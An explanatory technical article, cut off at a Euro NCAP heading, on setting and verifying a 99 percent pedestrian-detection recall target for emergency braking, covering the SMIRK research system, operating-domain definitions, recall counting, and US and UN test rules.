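# Detection-recall requirements for pedestrian emergency braking: setting, bounding and verifying a 99 percent target, with and without adversarial inputs

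## What a pedestrian braking system does and what recall measures

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking is a driver-assistance function that applies a car's brakes, without waiting for the driver, when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. The driver remains in charge, and the function acts only in the last few seconds before an impact. It has to detect an object in the car's path and recognize it as a pedestrian. Radar measures distance and speed well but gives little indication of what an object is, so developers add a camera and a learned detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled images to draw a box around each pedestrian in a new image.

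Learned detectors miss some pedestrians, and engineers cannot tell which ones by inspecting the network's millions of parameters. A developer can instead require a minimum recall, the share of pedestrians present that the detector finds, and test whether the detector meets it. Such a requirement might read "at least 99 percent recall within the ODD", where the ODD (operational design domain) is the set of conditions for which the developer designs the function. The 99 percent figure does not appear to come from any law or standard; the developer chooses this target and has to justify it.

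### SMIRK and the standards around it

Researchers can study such a requirement from end to end only with a system whose code, training images and safety argument are all open. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that the research community lacked such a system, and presented their own, SMIRK. RISE Research Institutes of Sweden developed it with Swedish engineering firms, including Semcon and Infotiv, in a two-year project with equal public and industry funding. The team released the software with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

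SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, and RISE forbids any use of it in real vehicles. All results about it therefore concern simulated pedestrians and roads.

ISO 26262, which ISO describes as a framework for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called SOTIF, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working detector fails to recognise a child far down the road. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method, developed at the University of York, for building the safety case for a machine-learning component. SMIRK's developers followed SOTIF and AMLAS, and assumed that the rest of the car met ISO 26262.

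Neither SOTIF nor AMLAS specifies a recall figure. AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk from the wider safety process. Borg and colleagues note that under standards such as SOTIF, each organisation must collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

### From radar to brakes

When a car travels at 70 km/h, SMIRK's top design speed, toward a pedestrian standing still in its lane, the radar detects an object and tracks its relative speed. The software uses these readings to compute the time to collision (TTC), the seconds until impact if car and pedestrian keep their present motion. SMIRK takes no further action until TTC drops below 4 seconds. At 70 km/h the car covers 19.4 metres a second, so this happens when the pedestrian is about 78 metres away.

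Once TTC is under 4 seconds, SMIRK sends the most recent camera image to the pedestrian detector. The detector is a YOLOv5 model, an off-the-shelf network that the project trained on its own simulated images (Socha, Borg and Henriksson, 2022, *SMIRK*). The network divides the image into a grid, predicts boxes for each cell with a confidence score for each box, and discards duplicates. SMIRK treats any remaining box that scores at least 0.448 as a pedestrian detection.

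Before a detection can trigger the brakes, it must pass what the developers call a safety cage. The cage contains an out-of-distribution detector, which rejects images unlike the training data. SMIRK uses an autoencoder for this, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it was trained on SMIRK's pedestrians, it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, and the cage rejects any detection whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The autoencoder processes only the patch of image around the bounding box, because when Borg and colleagues gave it whole images, the background obscured the difference between a pedestrian and a plain shape such as a cone. They also switch it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were unreliable.

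Finally, a rule engine applies common-sense checks, for example that a pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the detection also passes these, SMIRK brakes at full power, which is the only braking level in the present version.

The cage is meant to prevent ghost braking, which is emergency braking when no pedestrian is on a collision course. According to the project's hazard analysis, a driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian, but cannot counteract the car braking hard for no reason. However, the cage also lowers recall, because the stages after YOLOv5 can remove detections but not add them. If the autoencoder rejects a real pedestrian, the car continues as if YOLOv5 had not detected them.

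### Counting hits and misses

Testers score a detector by comparing its boxes with the true ones, which in SMIRK's case the simulator provides. The boxes almost never match exactly, so testers need a rule for when a predicted box counts as a hit. The usual rule sets a minimum intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 3,000 pixels, the total area is 5,000, and the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33, although half of the predicted box still overlaps the true one. Borg and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5.

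Now imagine a test on 1,000 images, of which 900 show one pedestrian and 100 show none. The counts are invented:

| What the image shows | What the detector did | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Drew a box with IoU of 0.5 or more | 890 |
| Pedestrian | Drew a box with IoU below 0.5 | 6 |
| Pedestrian | Drew no box | 4 |
| No pedestrian | Drew a box | 9 |
| No pedestrian | Drew no box | 91 |

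Padilla, Passos and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit*, give the standard definitions. A true positive (TP) is a correct detection of a real object, here 890. A false positive (FP) is a box on nothing or a badly placed box on something real, here 9 + 6 = 15. A false negative (FN) is a real object without a correct detection, here 4 + 6 = 10, because the six misplaced boxes leave their pedestrians unmatched. From these follow:

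- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 890 / 900 = 98.9 percent.
- Precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, = TP / (TP + FP) = 890 / 905 = 98.3 percent.
- False positives per image = FP / images tested = 15 / 1,000 = 0.015.

This detector just fails a 99 percent target. If a tester counted only the four pedestrians without any box as misses, recall would be 890 / 894, or 99.6 percent, and the detector would pass. Borg and colleagues define a false negative this way in their text, as a pedestrian for whom the model predicts no box. But in their results tables, true positives and false negatives add up to the total number of pedestrian images, so a badly placed box was counted as a miss.

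One argument for the lenient count is that a poorly fitting box can still justify braking. In one example image from the safety case, the box for a real pedestrian has an IoU of only 0.3, but Borg and colleagues point out that braking would be right if that person were on a collision course. A false positive in the image statistics is thus not the same as ghost braking on the road.

Recall also depends on the confidence threshold the developer sets. Padilla and colleagues describe a test with twelve cats in which a threshold of 86 percent yields eight correct boxes and no false ones. Lowering the threshold to 76 percent yields eleven correct boxes and one false one, so recall rises from 67 to 92 percent. A detector that drew every possible box would find every pedestrian but be useless, so a recall target means little without a limit on false positives. Hawkins and colleagues also warn against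 relying too heavily on any single measure.

The false-positive limit is expressed per image because true negatives have no useful meaning in object detection. The false-positive rate used in medical testing divides false alarms by all the cases in which an alarm would have been wrong, so it requires a count of true negatives. In object detection, a true negative would be any region without a pedestrian around which the detector correctly drew no box. SMIRK's camera image measures 752 by 480 pixels and contains roughly 33 billion possible rectangles, nearly all of them true negatives. Dividing 15 false boxes by about that many rectangles for each image gives a rate of practically zero, as it would for a far worse detector. Accuracy, if it included those rectangles, would be close to 100 percent even for a detector that never drew a box. The 91 empty images in the table cannot serve as the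 count of true negatives, since they are images rather than boxes. At ten images a second, 0.015 false positives per image would mean a false box about every seven seconds of continuous detection, though SMIRK uses its camera only when the radar reports an object on a collision course.

### Frames and encounters

All these figures treat each camera image as a separate trial, so any recall among them is frame recall. Pedestrians need high encounter recall, which is the share of whole approaches in which the system detects the person early and steadily enough for the car to brake.

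Encounter recall can be higher or lower than frame recall. Suppose a test has 90 approaches in which the pedestrian is in view for four seconds, giving 40 images each, and 40 approaches in which the pedestrian appears one second before impact, giving 10 images each, at a speed from which the car can still stop. If the detector misses 40 of these 4,000 images, frame recall is 99 percent. If the misses are single images in 40 different long approaches, each delays braking by at most a tenth of a second, and encounter recall is 100 percent. If they instead cover every image in four short approaches, the car never brakes for four of the 130 pedestrians, and encounter recall is 96.9 percent. The second pattern is more worrying and no less likely, because consecutive images look nearly alike, and whatever hides the pedestrian in one tends to hide them in the next. The sudden encounters that leave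 the least room for error also contribute the fewest images to frame recall.

SMIRK's design adds a further gap between the two measures. Under the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", its cage keeps rejecting an object it has rejected once, whatever later images contain. A single wrong rejection early in an approach therefore prevents SMIRK from braking for that pedestrian, even if YOLOv5 finds the pedestrian in every frame. Perfect detection also does not guarantee that the car stops in time. In two of the project's simulated tests, SMIRK braked at the first possible frame and still hit the pedestrian, who had started only 15 or 20 metres from the car.

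### Conditions and attackers

The requirement applies only "within the ODD" because no detector works everywhere. The operational design domain (ODD) lists the road, speed, light, weather and road users for which the developer designs the function. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow. For example, it covers only a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. Recall measured under these conditions does not carry over to a city street. *PCICF* (2025), a later project that extends SMIRK's images to groups of people, describes the original images as insufficiently representative of inner-city crossings.

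SMIRK's domain excludes fog and dirt on the lens, but a developer who wanted to include them could photograph pedestrians in fog and measure how much recall drops. Fog occurs with some frequency regardless of the detector and degrades many images a little, so average recall over a fair sample of foggy scenes describes its effect reasonably well. An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen in order to cause an error, such as a jacket with a printed pattern that an attacker has tuned until the detector no longer draws a box around the wearer. The attacker looks for one pattern that works and then uses it every time, so average recall over ordinary clothing doesn't predict recall against that pattern. A lone pedestrian could also wear the jacket on a rural road on a clear day, with every condition in SMIRK's domain satisfied.

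The documents behind SMIRK's safety case mostly do not address this problem. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from SOTIF, so Borg and colleagues do not discuss security. AMLAS defines robustness as coping with inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, and its examples are flooded roads and sensor failure. SMIRK's autoencoder also helps little, because rejecting the strange jacket as an anomaly would leave its wearer just as unprotected.

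### What "at least 99 percent recall within the ODD" leaves open

The sentence does not specify whether it means the recall of YOLOv5 alone, of the detector and safety cage together, or of whole encounters. In SMIRK's verification, the autoencoder alone lowered frame recall within 50 metres from above 99 percent to below it.

The reported figure also depends on how detections are counted, including how badly placed boxes are treated and which images are in the denominator. Within 80 metres, the same hits by SMIRK's detector amount to 99.86 percent of the images with a pedestrian but 96.1 percent of all images. Borg and colleagues report both figures.

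The strength of the evidence for a recall figure is unrelated to the confidence score the detector gives a box. A detector with a true recall of 97 percent would still find at least 99 pedestrians in 100 independent trials about one time in five. Thousands of images from only a few approaches to a pedestrian provide less evidence than their number suggests, because neighbouring frames are far from independent.

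Finally, the requirement does not specify which attackers, if any, the detector has to withstand. A detector might find 99 percent of ordinary pedestrians but none of those wearing the attacker's jacket, and a tester could not tell from the requirement whether that detector passes.

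## Writing down the operating conditions

A tester can check "at least 99 percent recall within the ODD" only if the developer has described the ODD precisely enough to decide whether any given test image belongs in it. Stating limits also helps by making the range of possible inputs less complex, according to *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020).

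Developers can work from a taxonomy, a branching checklist of conditions, which makes it harder to forget one. Under roads, for instance, it might list surface, lanes and markings, and the developer enters the permitted values for each. Borg and colleagues used a taxonomy that Thorn and colleagues developed in 2018 for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. ISO (2023) has since published ISO 34503, a standard that covers both the taxonomy and the format for defining an ODD. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* (2023), the standard's taxonomy has three top-level categories: scenery (fixed things such as roads and traffic lights), environmental conditions (such as weather) and dynamic elements (everything that moves).

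ISO says the standard applies mainly to level 3 and level 4 systems, in which the car does all the driving under certain conditions. SMIRK is a level 1 system, which only assists the driver. Its developers could still use the checklist, but a self-driving car can respond to leaving its ODD in ways that an emergency brake cannot.

### Two ODDs compared

Gauerhof and colleagues wrote requirements for a self-driving car that has to stop at pedestrian crossings, and Borg and colleagues adapted many of them for SMIRK. The ODDs themselves are quite different. SMIRK's complete specification is long and sits in the project's code repository, but the published summary covers the main attributes:

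| Attribute | SMIRK | Gauerhof and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Single-lane asphalt with clear lane markings and a gravel shoulder, among open green fields | Urban UK roads with a pedestrian crossing |
| Car's speed | At most 70 km/h | 60 km/h in the stopping calculation |
| Other traffic | None | No limit given |
| Pedestrians | None or one, standing still or moving in a constant direction at a constant speed below 15 km/h | Varied in age, size and number, crossing only at the crossing |
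| Light | Daytime with the sun overhead, headlights off | Daylight |
| Weather | Clear | Variable |
| Sensors | No dirt | Must cope with specified component failures |

The two ODDs have no roads in common, and one is easier for a tester to apply than the other. "Clear" excludes fog, whereas "variable" doesn't specify how much fog the detector must handle. Gauerhof and colleagues recognise this problem and call for developers to define the range of lighting and weather explicitly, because a network trained on too little variation can learn to rely on incidental features of its images.

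### How each boundary changes the claim

The speed limit determines how far away the detector has to work. If SMIRK's limit were raised from 70 to 100 km/h, the camera search for a stationary pedestrian would begin at 111 metres instead of 78. SMIRK's data requirements stop at 100 metres, so there would be no evidence for the first 11 metres of the approach.

Weather affects stopping distance as well as the image. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that a car braking comfortably on a damp road loses about 20 km/h every second, and conclude that it needs around 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h. They therefore require the detector to identify pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. Braking at that rate takes three seconds and covers 25 metres, and they do not explain the other 25. If the ODD included snow, the detector would have to identify pedestrians from farther away, where they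 look smaller.

The description of the pedestrians determines which misses count against recall. SMIRK covers only upright people, so failing to detect someone who has fallen in the road does not lower its recall. Borg and colleagues took the range of people from the simulator's catalogue of figures instead of from accident statistics or observations of traffic. That range is narrower than the word "pedestrian" suggests, with eight figures: six adults in various kinds of clothing, one male road worker and one boy.

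SMIRK's published recall varies most with distance. With the safety cage active, the system detected children in 50,402 of 50,696 images taken within 80 metres, a recall of 99.4 percent. Beyond 80 metres it detected them in 12,803 of 16,838, or 76.0 percent, because a distant child occupies very few pixels. SMIRK therefore meets a 99 percent requirement for children within 80 metres, but not one that covers all distances, over which its recall was about 94 percent.

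Borg and colleagues label images beyond 80 metres as outside the ODD, but their summary of the ODD sets no distance limit. The 80 metres comes from their performance requirements. The limit fits the design for a stationary child, because the camera search then begins at 78 metres. But the ODD also allows a child to run toward the car at almost 15 km/h. Car and child then approach each other at up to 85 km/h, and the search begins at about 94 metres. For roughly the first six images, SMIRK is working at a range where it misses about one child image in four. These misses probably matter little in practice, because the detector has several chances to find the child while there is still room to brake. But a tester who applied the published ODD literally would count misses that Borg and colleagues leave out.

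### The state of the camera

ISO's three categories describe the world around the car, but a camera can also wear out, get dirty or come loose. SMIRK's ODD addresses this in one line, which excludes dirt on the sensors. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025), led from the University of York, proposes a more systematic method.

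Engineers begin by listing noise factors, which are things that degrade a camera's output. Shahbeigi and colleagues start from thirty factors compiled in earlier work by Li and colleagues and arrive at a table of 22, in five groups:

- differences between individual cameras, such as a misaligned lens or impurities in the glass;
- changes over time, such as ageing electronics, a degrading lens or a mounting loosened by vibration;
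- usage, such as scratches, contaminants or a sensor knocked out of place;
- environment, such as low light, extreme temperature or a saturated sensor;
- interactions with the rest of the car, such as windscreen distortion, electromagnetic interference and, in a single line, malicious attacks.

They keep only factors that change the brightness or position of pixels, and drop any that merely slow the camera or make it lose images. This choice suits frame recall better than encounter recall, because if the camera loses half its images, the detector may have perfect recall on the rest and still find a pedestrian too late.

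Next, the engineers give every factor a few discrete states. Misalignment is either absent or present, and lens scratches are normal, low or high. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe low scratches as tolerable for the detector and high ones as impairing detection. Those definitions are partly circular, because a tester would have to know how well the detector performs before classifying a lens. Defining the states by a measurement of the lens, such as the share of its surface that is scratched, would avoid this.

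The engineers then list every combination of states within a group and remove the impossible ones. The usage group has four factors with two states and two with three, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. Shahbeigi and colleagues report 108 after removal. They do not say which ones they removed, but assuming that an impact to the vehicle always displaces the sensor would eliminate the 36 combinations with an impact and a well-placed sensor, leaving exactly 108. Such an assumption needs checking, because if an impact can leave the sensor in place, the developer has removed conditions that occur on the road.

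The other groups have 72, 36, 12 and 24 combinations. These counts equal the products of the numbers of states of their factors, so no combinations were removed. All five groups together have 252 combinations. Combining factors across groups would produce about 81 million, too many to test one by one. Because the groups are kept separate, no row combines a scratched lens with low light, although the two together may be worse than either alone.

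Finally, the developer attaches the performance requirement to each remaining combination. Shahbeigi and colleagues adapt the crossing requirement from Gauerhof and colleagues. The adapted version requires the detector to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing at 50 metres under all the conditions of row 1, which represents a camera in perfect order. Further rows describe progressively worse cameras.

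With a separate requirement for each condition, high recall in good conditions cannot compensate for low recall in bad ones, as it can under a single requirement for the whole ODD. In an invented example, 2 percent of test images come from a badly scratched lens. The detector finds 60 percent of pedestrians in those images and 99.8 percent in the rest. Its average recall is 99.0 percent, so it passes a single 99 percent requirement, but it clearly fails one written for scratched lenses.

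Row 108 of the usage table describes a camera that is displaced, contaminated, heavily obstructed and deeply scratched, on a car that has suffered an impact. No developer could promise 99 percent recall under those conditions. Under this method, experts must decide whether to exclude the row from the ODD or set a lower target for it. Shahbeigi and colleagues present their work as a position paper. Its expert judgements are only illustrative, and they tested no detector. They leave choosing which combinations to test first to future work.

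### Failures inside and outside the ODD

When a braking system hits a pedestrian in a test, the developer has to decide whether the system violated the requirement or met a situation that the requirement does not cover. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) developed a method for making that decision and tried it on a simulated car. The car had a YOLOv5 detector, from the same family as SMIRK's, and a simple controller that braked when the detector reported a pedestrian with enough confidence. They trained the detector on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs, and tested it in the CARLA driving simulator. A search program varied the scenarios and favoured those that led to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking.

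Bennaceur and colleagues first made 25 baseline runs in fixed weather, in which the detector was unreliable for both adults and children. They then varied one or two conditions at a time. When they changed only the pedestrian's size, the system recognised adults fairly consistently but never detected children with enough confidence to brake. Varying distance and crossing direction, with 15 runs per combination, produced failures at short range, including one with an adult that they attributed to a cluttered background. When they changed the brightness of clothing, the system braked late for at least one brightly dressed adult. In five runs with each type of pedestrian at 50 percent fog, it missed the children every time and sometimes detected adults late.

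Bennaceur and colleagues count a collision as a valid failure only if the scenario lies within the intended conditions. The cases of missed children qualify, because children are ordinary pedestrians and the weather was normal. They also count failures in 50 percent fog, a density they consider plausible on real roads. They instead treat failures in extreme fog as a sign that the developers had not stated the limits of visibility.

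The distinction is sound, but it depends on a written boundary. "50 percent fog" is a simulator setting that nobody could measure on a road, so an ODD would have to give visibility in metres. The classification also changes with the ODD. Under SMIRK's ODD, a missed child at 40 metres on a clear day is a breach. Any collision in fog is outside SMIRK's claim, but it might be a breach under the "variable weather" of Gauerhof and colleagues.

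Once developers have classified a failure, they can change the system, the requirement or the stated conditions. Bennaceur and colleagues tried several such changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger version of YOLOv5 | Average precision up from 0.47 to 0.55, but braking still late at short range |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled children | Collisions in the failing child scenarios down from 100 percent to 0 in normal weather; successful braking in fog up from 0 to 100 percent |
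| Further training on 50 labelled failures | Confidence up by less than 5 percent, failures with children and in fog remained |
| Gentle braking from 30 percent confidence, full braking above 85 percent | Child collisions down from 100 percent to 8 percent (2 of 25 runs) |
| Explicit visibility limits, thresholds and braking guarantees | Narrower and clearer claim, same detector |

Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger network's late braking on its extra computing time, but computing time rose only from 5.6 to 7.2 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so something else was probably responsible. The other results are encouraging but rest on few runs. Two collisions in 25 are compatible with a true collision rate of about 1 to 26 percent. The team also says that the experiment was not designed to show that their method is better than another,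 and that no outside stakeholders helped judge which failures were acceptable.

The experiment shows that at least some of the failures came from gaps in the training data and could be fixed. A developer could also have met the requirement by restricting the ODD to adults after the system missed children, but that would not have prevented any collisions.

### Does a narrow ODD make 99 percent too easy?

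A developer can raise recall by excluding cases the detector handles poorly, and readers cannot tell from the percentage alone how much was excluded. The developer cannot exclude test conditions that regulators fix by law, but can still choose which other conditions to include.

Excluding a single condition from the ODD, such as darkness, can matter a great deal. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Designing and Assessing Vehicle Safety Functions with a Use Case Approach*, David Heeren and Mircea Gradu report that 76 percent of the 6,283 pedestrians killed on US roads in 2018 died in dark conditions. They also report that pedestrian braking systems frequently failed in the dark in tests by NHTSA and the motoring organisation AAA. If a system had 99 percent recall but a daylight-only ODD, the recall figure would not apply to the conditions in which about three quarters of those deaths occurred.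 Heeren and Gradu worked for Velodyne, a maker of lidar, the laser sensor they recommend for night use, so their recommendation should be treated with caution, but their commercial interest is not a reason to doubt the number of deaths.

A narrow ODD can still be legitimate. Borg and colleagues chose ideal conditions so that they could complete a safety case at all, and they make no claim about real roads. A product with a narrow ODD is defensible only if nobody relies on the function outside it. Gauerhof and colleagues, for example, require adequate detection from their self-driving car only within the ODD because the car switches to a fail-safe mode or to manual driving outside it.

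An emergency brake cannot hand over control when fog sets in, because the driver is already driving. It can only keep operating or switch itself off. A detector that finds 60 percent of pedestrians in fog protects more people than one that is off, but more ghost braking could outweigh that benefit, and nobody has measured the detector's false detections in fog either. The developer would need to test it in fog to choose sensibly, and could then include fog in the ODD with its own, lower recall target, much as the York method would allow.

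Either response also requires the car to detect that it has left its ODD. ISO's standard includes a clause on monitoring ODD attributes, but some attributes are much easier to monitor than others. A car can measure its own speed and check whether its headlights are on, and a map can supply the type of road. But SMIRK's limit of one upright pedestrian is almost impossible to monitor independently, because the system gets its information about pedestrians from the detector whose misses are the problem. If the detector misses a second person, the car gets no signal that it has left the ODD.

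Light and weather fall between these extremes. An early version of SMIRK's autoencoder, which processed whole images, showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog. Borg and colleagues gave up this ability when they switched to processing only the patch around the detected pedestrian, though they expect future designs to combine checks on different parts of the image. The current autoencoder runs less than 4 seconds before impact, so even if it recognised fog, a warning would come too late to change how the driver approached the scene. A separate whole-image check running throughout the journey could warn the driver earlier.

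Heeren and Gradu argue that if a function fails in conditions it was meant to handle, the manufacturer must either improve it or remove those conditions from the ODD and make the limit obvious to buyers. They suggest names such as "Daytime PAEB" (pedestrian automatic emergency braking) and a sticker on new cars listing the conditions in which each function works. They reject the reply that the driver is responsible anyway. SOTIF requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and its example is an inattentive driver using a level 2 system, which can steer and control speed under supervision. Heeren and Gradu think the same reasoning should apply when a car fails to brake.

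This matters for SMIRK because its hazard analysis relies on the driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian. That is reasonable if the driver is watching the road, but less so if they pay less attention at night because they believe the car will stop by itself. SMIRK runs in the background and has no driver interface, so it cannot display anything during a journey to correct that belief. A sticker at the dealership would help the buyer, but probably not someone who borrows the car.

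## What vehicle regulations and safety ratings test

Regulators and rating organisations test whole cars. They drive a car towards a mannequin on a track and record whether it stops in time or, in some tests, its speed at impact. The US standard, the UN regulation and the European rating programme set no recall figure for the detector. A developer who chooses 99 percent therefore has to show that a car with that detector recall will pass these tests.

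### The US standard

Congress ordered a rule on automatic emergency braking in its 2021 infrastructure law. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* introduced Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. The standard covers new cars and light trucks with a maximum loaded weight of up to 4,536 kg. It requires them to avoid pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight, since most pedestrian deaths occur in the dark.

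Car makers and their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked the agency to reconsider several parts of the standard. In its reply, NHTSA (2024) separates an equipment requirement from a performance requirement. The equipment requirement is that the system brakes for a pedestrian at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h when a collision is imminent. The performance requirement is that the car does not touch the mannequin in a set of track tests. FMVSS 127 specifies these pedestrian scenarios:

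| Mannequin | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking across from the right | 10–60 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| Adult running across from the left | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Child crossing from the right, at first hidden by parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | Daylight and darkness |

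Testers run the dark scenarios with low beams and again with high beams, and they can pick any speed within the range. SMIRK could not meet this standard because its operational design domain excludes darkness. A car has to brake for a pedestrian at speeds between 65 and 73 km/h, but no test checks whether it stops in time.

The car makers asked NHTSA to tolerate contact at up to 10 km/h. The agency refused because it judged that avoiding contact altogether is practicable and meets the need for safety. The allowance would have made little difference to when a car must start braking. A car travelling at 40 km/h and braking at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs 7.7 metres to stop. If it starts braking 0.04 seconds after the last possible moment, it hits the pedestrian at about 10 km/h, and if it starts 0.15 seconds late, it hits at about 19 km/h. The Alliance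 pointed out that in NHTSA's own research on three vehicles, the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A designer can allow for that variation by making the car brake earlier, but the car will then also brake for more people who would have stopped at the kerb.

NHTSA lets the manufacturer choose when the brakes come on and how hard, as long as the car doesn't touch the test device. The standard also sets no limit on how many camera images the detector may miss. Suppose a system like SMIRK approaches the standing adult at 55 km/h. It starts checking images 4 seconds before impact and has to brake by about 1 second before, so it has roughly 30 images in which to find the pedestrian. A detector that succeeded in only every fifth image, a frame recall of 20 percent, would lose at most half a second and still stop in time. The hidden child is much harder. If the child comes into view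 1.2 seconds before impact at 50 km/h, the car can miss only about three images in a row and still stop in time.

FMVSS 127 also includes two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more of braking to what the driver applies. Neither test includes a pedestrian, so a car that brakes for people waiting on the pavement could pass both.

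### No second attempts

Track test results vary from run to run, and the car makers asked NHTSA to allow repeated attempts, for example by passing a car that avoids contact in five runs out of seven. They noted that FMVSS 135, the US standard for ordinary brakes, allows several attempts at some tests. NHTSA rejected the request, saying that the two kinds of testing are distinct and that a standard without repeats is practicable and meets the need for safety. It answered a related complaint about variation between individual cars by saying that manufacturers control this variation and that every car they sell has to meet the minimum.

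The choice of pass criterion matters a great deal for an unreliable system. A car that avoids the mannequin in 80 percent of runs has an 85 percent chance of succeeding in at least five out of seven, but only a 21 percent chance of succeeding in all seven. The standard as issued counts any contact as a failure.

This makes 99 percent a rather low target for a manufacturer. NHTSA has set no upper limit on the number of tests it may run on a car. A car that succeeds in 99 percent of independent runs has an 82 percent chance of completing twenty without contact. A 95 percent chance requires a success rate of 99.7 percent. These rates are for the whole car, so the detection system can miss some encounters only if the brakes and everything else work nearly perfectly.

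The two sides also disagreed about whether any fleet could do this. NHTSA relied partly on one 2023 model that met the requirements without being designed to and sold for less than the average new car. The Alliance answered that this car had avoided the vehicle ahead at every test speed, but not in every run of the most demanding test. NHTSA also cited results from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In the IIHS test with a stationary car at 70 km/h, the share of vehicles that avoided the target in every run rose from 10 percent for model year 2023 to 56 percent for 2024. However, a stationary car is a larger and more uniform target than a pedestrian at night. NHTSA also argued that the law allows it to set standards that force manufacturers to develop better technology, so it did not need to show that existing cars comply.

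### Where the US standard stands

The current compliance date is 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The Alliance challenged the standard in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the court suspended the case in February 2025 at the government's request, so that the new administration could review the standard. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the Department of Transportation told the court on 23 March 2026 that it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years.

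On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance dates for its automatic emergency braking mandate to September 2031 and, for small manufacturers, September 2032. The change is not final, although NHTSA's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests it is. The public has 60 days from publication in the Federal Register to comment. NHTSA is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, which suggests that it may reconsider more than the dates.

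The agency's explanation is somewhat at odds with its position in 2024. NHTSA now says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", and that 2025 models in preliminary tests had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars, and NHTSA warns in the notice that they may be unable to do so by 2029, which would prevent them from selling those cars. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* quotes the passage. The preliminary results support the car makers' doubts about performance in the dark, but they do not show that two more years will be enough.

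The Alliance welcomed the proposal but wants further changes. Its president, John Bozzella, said that the standard in its present form would make cars brake erratically, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama (*Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety call the delay unnecessary (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). David Harkey, the president of IIHS, had already criticised the original 2029 date as too late (Carrier Management, 2024).

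NHTSA also runs a consumer rating programme, the New Car Assessment Program. In December 2024 it added pedestrian braking to the programme from model year 2026, but it later postponed the change by one model year (NHTSA, 2025).

### UN Regulation 152

UN Regulation 152 applies in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and elsewhere, and the EU has required pedestrian braking on all new cars since July 2026. An approval authority, or a laboratory working for it, tests a model before the manufacturer may sell it. The regulation's pedestrian test is narrower than the US tests. A child-sized mannequin crosses the road at 5 km/h in daylight with nothing hiding it. The car approaches at 20 to 60 km/h and is tested both loaded and nearly empty.

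At the lower speeds, the car must avoid contact. At the higher speeds, it may hit the mannequin if braking has reduced the impact speed below the regulation's limit. A detector that finds the pedestrian a few tenths of a second late can therefore pass at 60 km/h in Europe but fail at the same speed in the United States.

Regulation 152 also allows some failed runs. The laboratory runs each scenario (one test set-up at one speed and one load) twice. If the car fails one run, the laboratory may repeat it once, and the car passes the scenario if it succeeds in two runs. Across all the pedestrian tests, no more than 10 percent of runs may fail, and the manufacturer and laboratory must analyse the cause of each failure.

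For example, a test with six scenarios needs at least twelve runs. If one run fails and its repeat succeeds, one run in thirteen has failed, or 7.7 percent, which is acceptable. Two failures make two in fourteen, or 14.3 percent, and the car fails the test. A car that succeeds in 90 percent of runs has a 62 percent chance of passing under this rule, compared with 28 percent if all twelve runs had to succeed. For a car that succeeds in 99 percent of runs, the chances are 99 and 89 percent. The tolerance therefore makes a good system less likely to fail by chance, but it also lets through a fair number of mediocre ones. The obligation to explain each failure partly offsets this, because a laboratory that finds a weakness in the detector can investigate it further.

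### Euro NCAP

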